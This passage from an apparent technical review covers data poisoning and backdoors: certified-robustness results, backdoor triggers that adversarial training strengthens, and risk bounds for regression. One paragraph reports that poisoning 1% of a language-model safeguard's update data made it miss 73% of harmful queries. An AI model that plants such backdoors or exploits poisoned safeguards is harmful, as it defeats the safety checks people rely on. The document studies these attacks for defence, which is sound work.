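Averaging both sides shows that the clean loss is at most the adversarial loss on the poisoned distribution. A learner who makes this adversarial loss small therefore also makes the clean loss small, without seeing clean data. Tao and colleagues state the theorem for classification and use a Wasserstein distance of order ∞ to define which poisoned distributions are allowed, but the argument works for any loss.

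The guarantee requires a training radius of at least r, because X may fall outside a smaller ball. It can also be loose. For the line f*(x) = 2x with noise variance 1 and r = 0.1, the true function has no excess loss on clean data, but the bound can allow an excess of 0.80. This happens because the attacker may already have moved the input by 0.1 in a harmful direction, and taking the maximum over the ball then moves it another 0.1.

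Some harm is unavoidable. If an attacker lowers every training input by 0.1, data from the line 2x looks exactly like clean data from the line 2x + 0.2 with inputs that are lower on average. A learner who doesn't know the distribution of clean inputs can't tell these cases apart, so every method has a squared error of at least 0.01 in one of them, however large the sample. A shift of size r leaves a squared error of order r², as does a future X-attack on a Lipschitz function.

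On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues allowed attacks to change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. A network with standard training classified 94.62% of clean test images correctly when its training data was clean. Under six attacks on the training data, its accuracy fell to between 9.40% and 61.35%. With adversarial training, accuracy under these attacks was between 82.84% and 86.74%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with accuracy between 10.52% and 63.36%. On clean training data, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%.

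In another test, with attacks of Euclidean length 0.5, the best training radius was between about 0.1 and 0.4, smaller than the theorem requires. Adding clean examples also helped, so clean data does not strengthen every kind of poisoning the way it strengthened backdoor attacks in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

### Retraining on attacked inputs

If a system retrains on the inputs it receives, a future X-attack can become a bounded shift of the training data. For example, if the website later records a flat's sale price with the false area the seller typed, the next model learns from a shifted input with a correct output.

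If every seller adds five square metres, retraining eventually makes f̂(75) equal to f*(70). Sellers who exaggerate then get accurate estimates, but an honest seller with 75 square metres gets the price of a 70-square-metre flat. R_r describes the risk in the first round. For later rounds, we need the risk of a model trained on shifted inputs and evaluated on honestly reported ones.

An attacker can also use the update process to plant a backdoor. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning 1% of the data used to update a language-model safeguard made it miss 73% of harmful queries, even with a rare trigger.

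### Does test-time robustness survive poisoning?

Tao and colleagues' theorem covers accuracy on clean inputs but not robustness to later shifts. The same reasoning covers both if the learner trains for the sum of the two attack radii. Suppose a poisoner has moved the training inputs by up to r and a later attacker can move new inputs by up to ρ. Every point the later attacker can reach then lies within r + ρ of X̃, so the adversarial loss at radius ρ on clean data is at most the adversarial loss at radius r + ρ on the poisoned data. Training for ρ alone doesn't give this guarantee.

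Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the gap in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation 0.25, and the two most common classes receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the copies, the answer provably stays the same for any shift shorter than

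0.125 · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. Shares of 98% and 2% give a certified radius of 0.51, and shares of 60% and 40% give only 0.06.

Mehra and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images of ships by at most 0.03 per pixel value and left their labels correct. For a network trained on noisy images, the average certified radius for clean test images of ships fell from 0.521 to 0.059, and the share of those images with a correct, certified answer fell from 85.76% to 26.84%. With two stronger training methods, the average radius fell less, from 0.593 to 0.379 and from 0.504 to 0.271. The certificates remained valid but covered much smaller changes to the test images.

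The sizes of the shifts help explain this. A change of 0.03 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of about 1.66, three times the original certified radius. The learner would have to train for shifts of about 2.2 to cover both attacks by adding the radii.

Poisons designed for ordinary training had much less effect on robust methods. One such attack cut accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% under standard training, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% under training with noisy images. Robust training can defeat a poisoner who did not expect it, but a poisoner who knows the method can design an attack around it. A threat model in which the poisoner knows the learner's algorithm, such as Zhao and Wan's, has to allow for such attacks.

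### Can robustness to small shifts make backdoors worse?

Backdoors provide the clearest evidence that defences don't always carry over between training and test time. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a visible trigger to 5% of the training images, kept the labels correct, and compared standard training with adversarial training.

| Data set | Accuracy under small shifts, standard → adversarial training | Backdoor success, standard → adversarial training |
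|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that a small change to the image can erase. A visible trigger survives small changes and reliably appears with the target class, so the network relies on it more. Tao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because the trigger changes an image by more than the training radius.

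The effect may be narrower than the word "trade-off" implies. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, published alongside the paper, argues that the experiments mainly show that robust networks use different features and therefore pick up triggers that agree with the labels. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the type and size of the perturbations used in training matter. Adversarial training against the wrong perturbations can strengthen a backdoor.

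Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes poisoned images harder to detect beforehand but backdoors easier to remove afterwards. On ImageNet, a removal method cut the success rate of a complex trigger to 4.0% in an adversarially trained network, compared with 39.8% in an ordinary one. But the attack used false labels on the ordinary network and correct labels on the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

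Recent work on language models gives little reason to expect that ordinary clean training will remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues instead recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for instance by requiring human approval for risky ones. This defence checks the agent's output, so it doesn't depend on whether a harmful command came from poisoned data or a manipulated input.

### One regression defence against both attacks

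The regression defences look alike because both may widen the bandwidth. Peng and Yang's local polynomial estimator may widen it to about r, and Zhao and Wan's Huber-loss estimator may widen it to about (m/n)^(1/(d+1)). With d = 1, r = 0.1 and 1% of the outputs false, both bandwidths are about 0.1.

The local polynomial estimator is linear in the outputs, so a single false output of unlimited size can shift its estimate by any amount, just as it can shift a local average. A wider window spreads that damage to more inputs. If false outputs are capped in size, widening the window helps. In one dimension, doubling the window width h halves the shift that a false output causes and doubles the range of inputs it affects, so its contribution to the average squared error falls by half.

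The Huber loss limits how much each output can influence the estimate, but not how much the estimate varies within a ball. If concentrated poisoning has left a spike in the estimate, a future X-attacker can therefore move inputs into it. Suppose f̂ is off by 1 on a stretch of width 0.01 and exact elsewhere, and f* is constant. The poisoning alone causes an average squared error of 0.01. If an attacker can also shift new inputs by up to 0.05 in either direction, any input in a stretch of width 0.11 can be moved into the spike, and the error rises to 0.11.

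A natural risk for such a combined attacker is

J(f̂, f*) = E_S sup_S̃ E_X sup_X′ [f̂_S̃(X′) − f*(X)]²,

with at most m false outputs and shifts of at most r. It equals P_m when r = 0 and R_r when m = 0. Existing theory on combined threats mostly concerns classification. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes formal results on backdoors under which some classes of classifiers always admit a defence, while for others finding one is computationally infeasible. No published theorem appears to give the minimax rate for J.

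For Lipschitz functions, however, the rate follows from results already described. Zhao and Wan's projected estimator g is itself Lipschitz, so shifting an input by up to r changes its value by at most Lr. Hence

|g(X′) − f*(X)| ≤ |g(X) − f*(X)| + Lr.

Squaring and averaging gives J(g, f*) ≤ 2P_m(g, f*) + 2L²r². With Zhao and Wan's bound on P_m, the joint risk is at most of order

r² + (m/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)) + n^(−2/(d+2)),

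up to powers of ln n. No method can improve on this by more than such powers, because the combined attacker can always use only one of the two attacks, and the separate lower bounds then apply.

The spike example shows that a second attack can multiply the harm to a badly chosen estimator. Against the best estimator, the two attacks combined do harm of the same order as the stronger attack alone, up to logarithmic factors. This result applies when the attacker corrupts outputs but leaves inputs genuine, because the density assumption then guarantees uncorrupted training points nearby. It does not cover a backdoor trigger placed in an empty region, where there are no such points.
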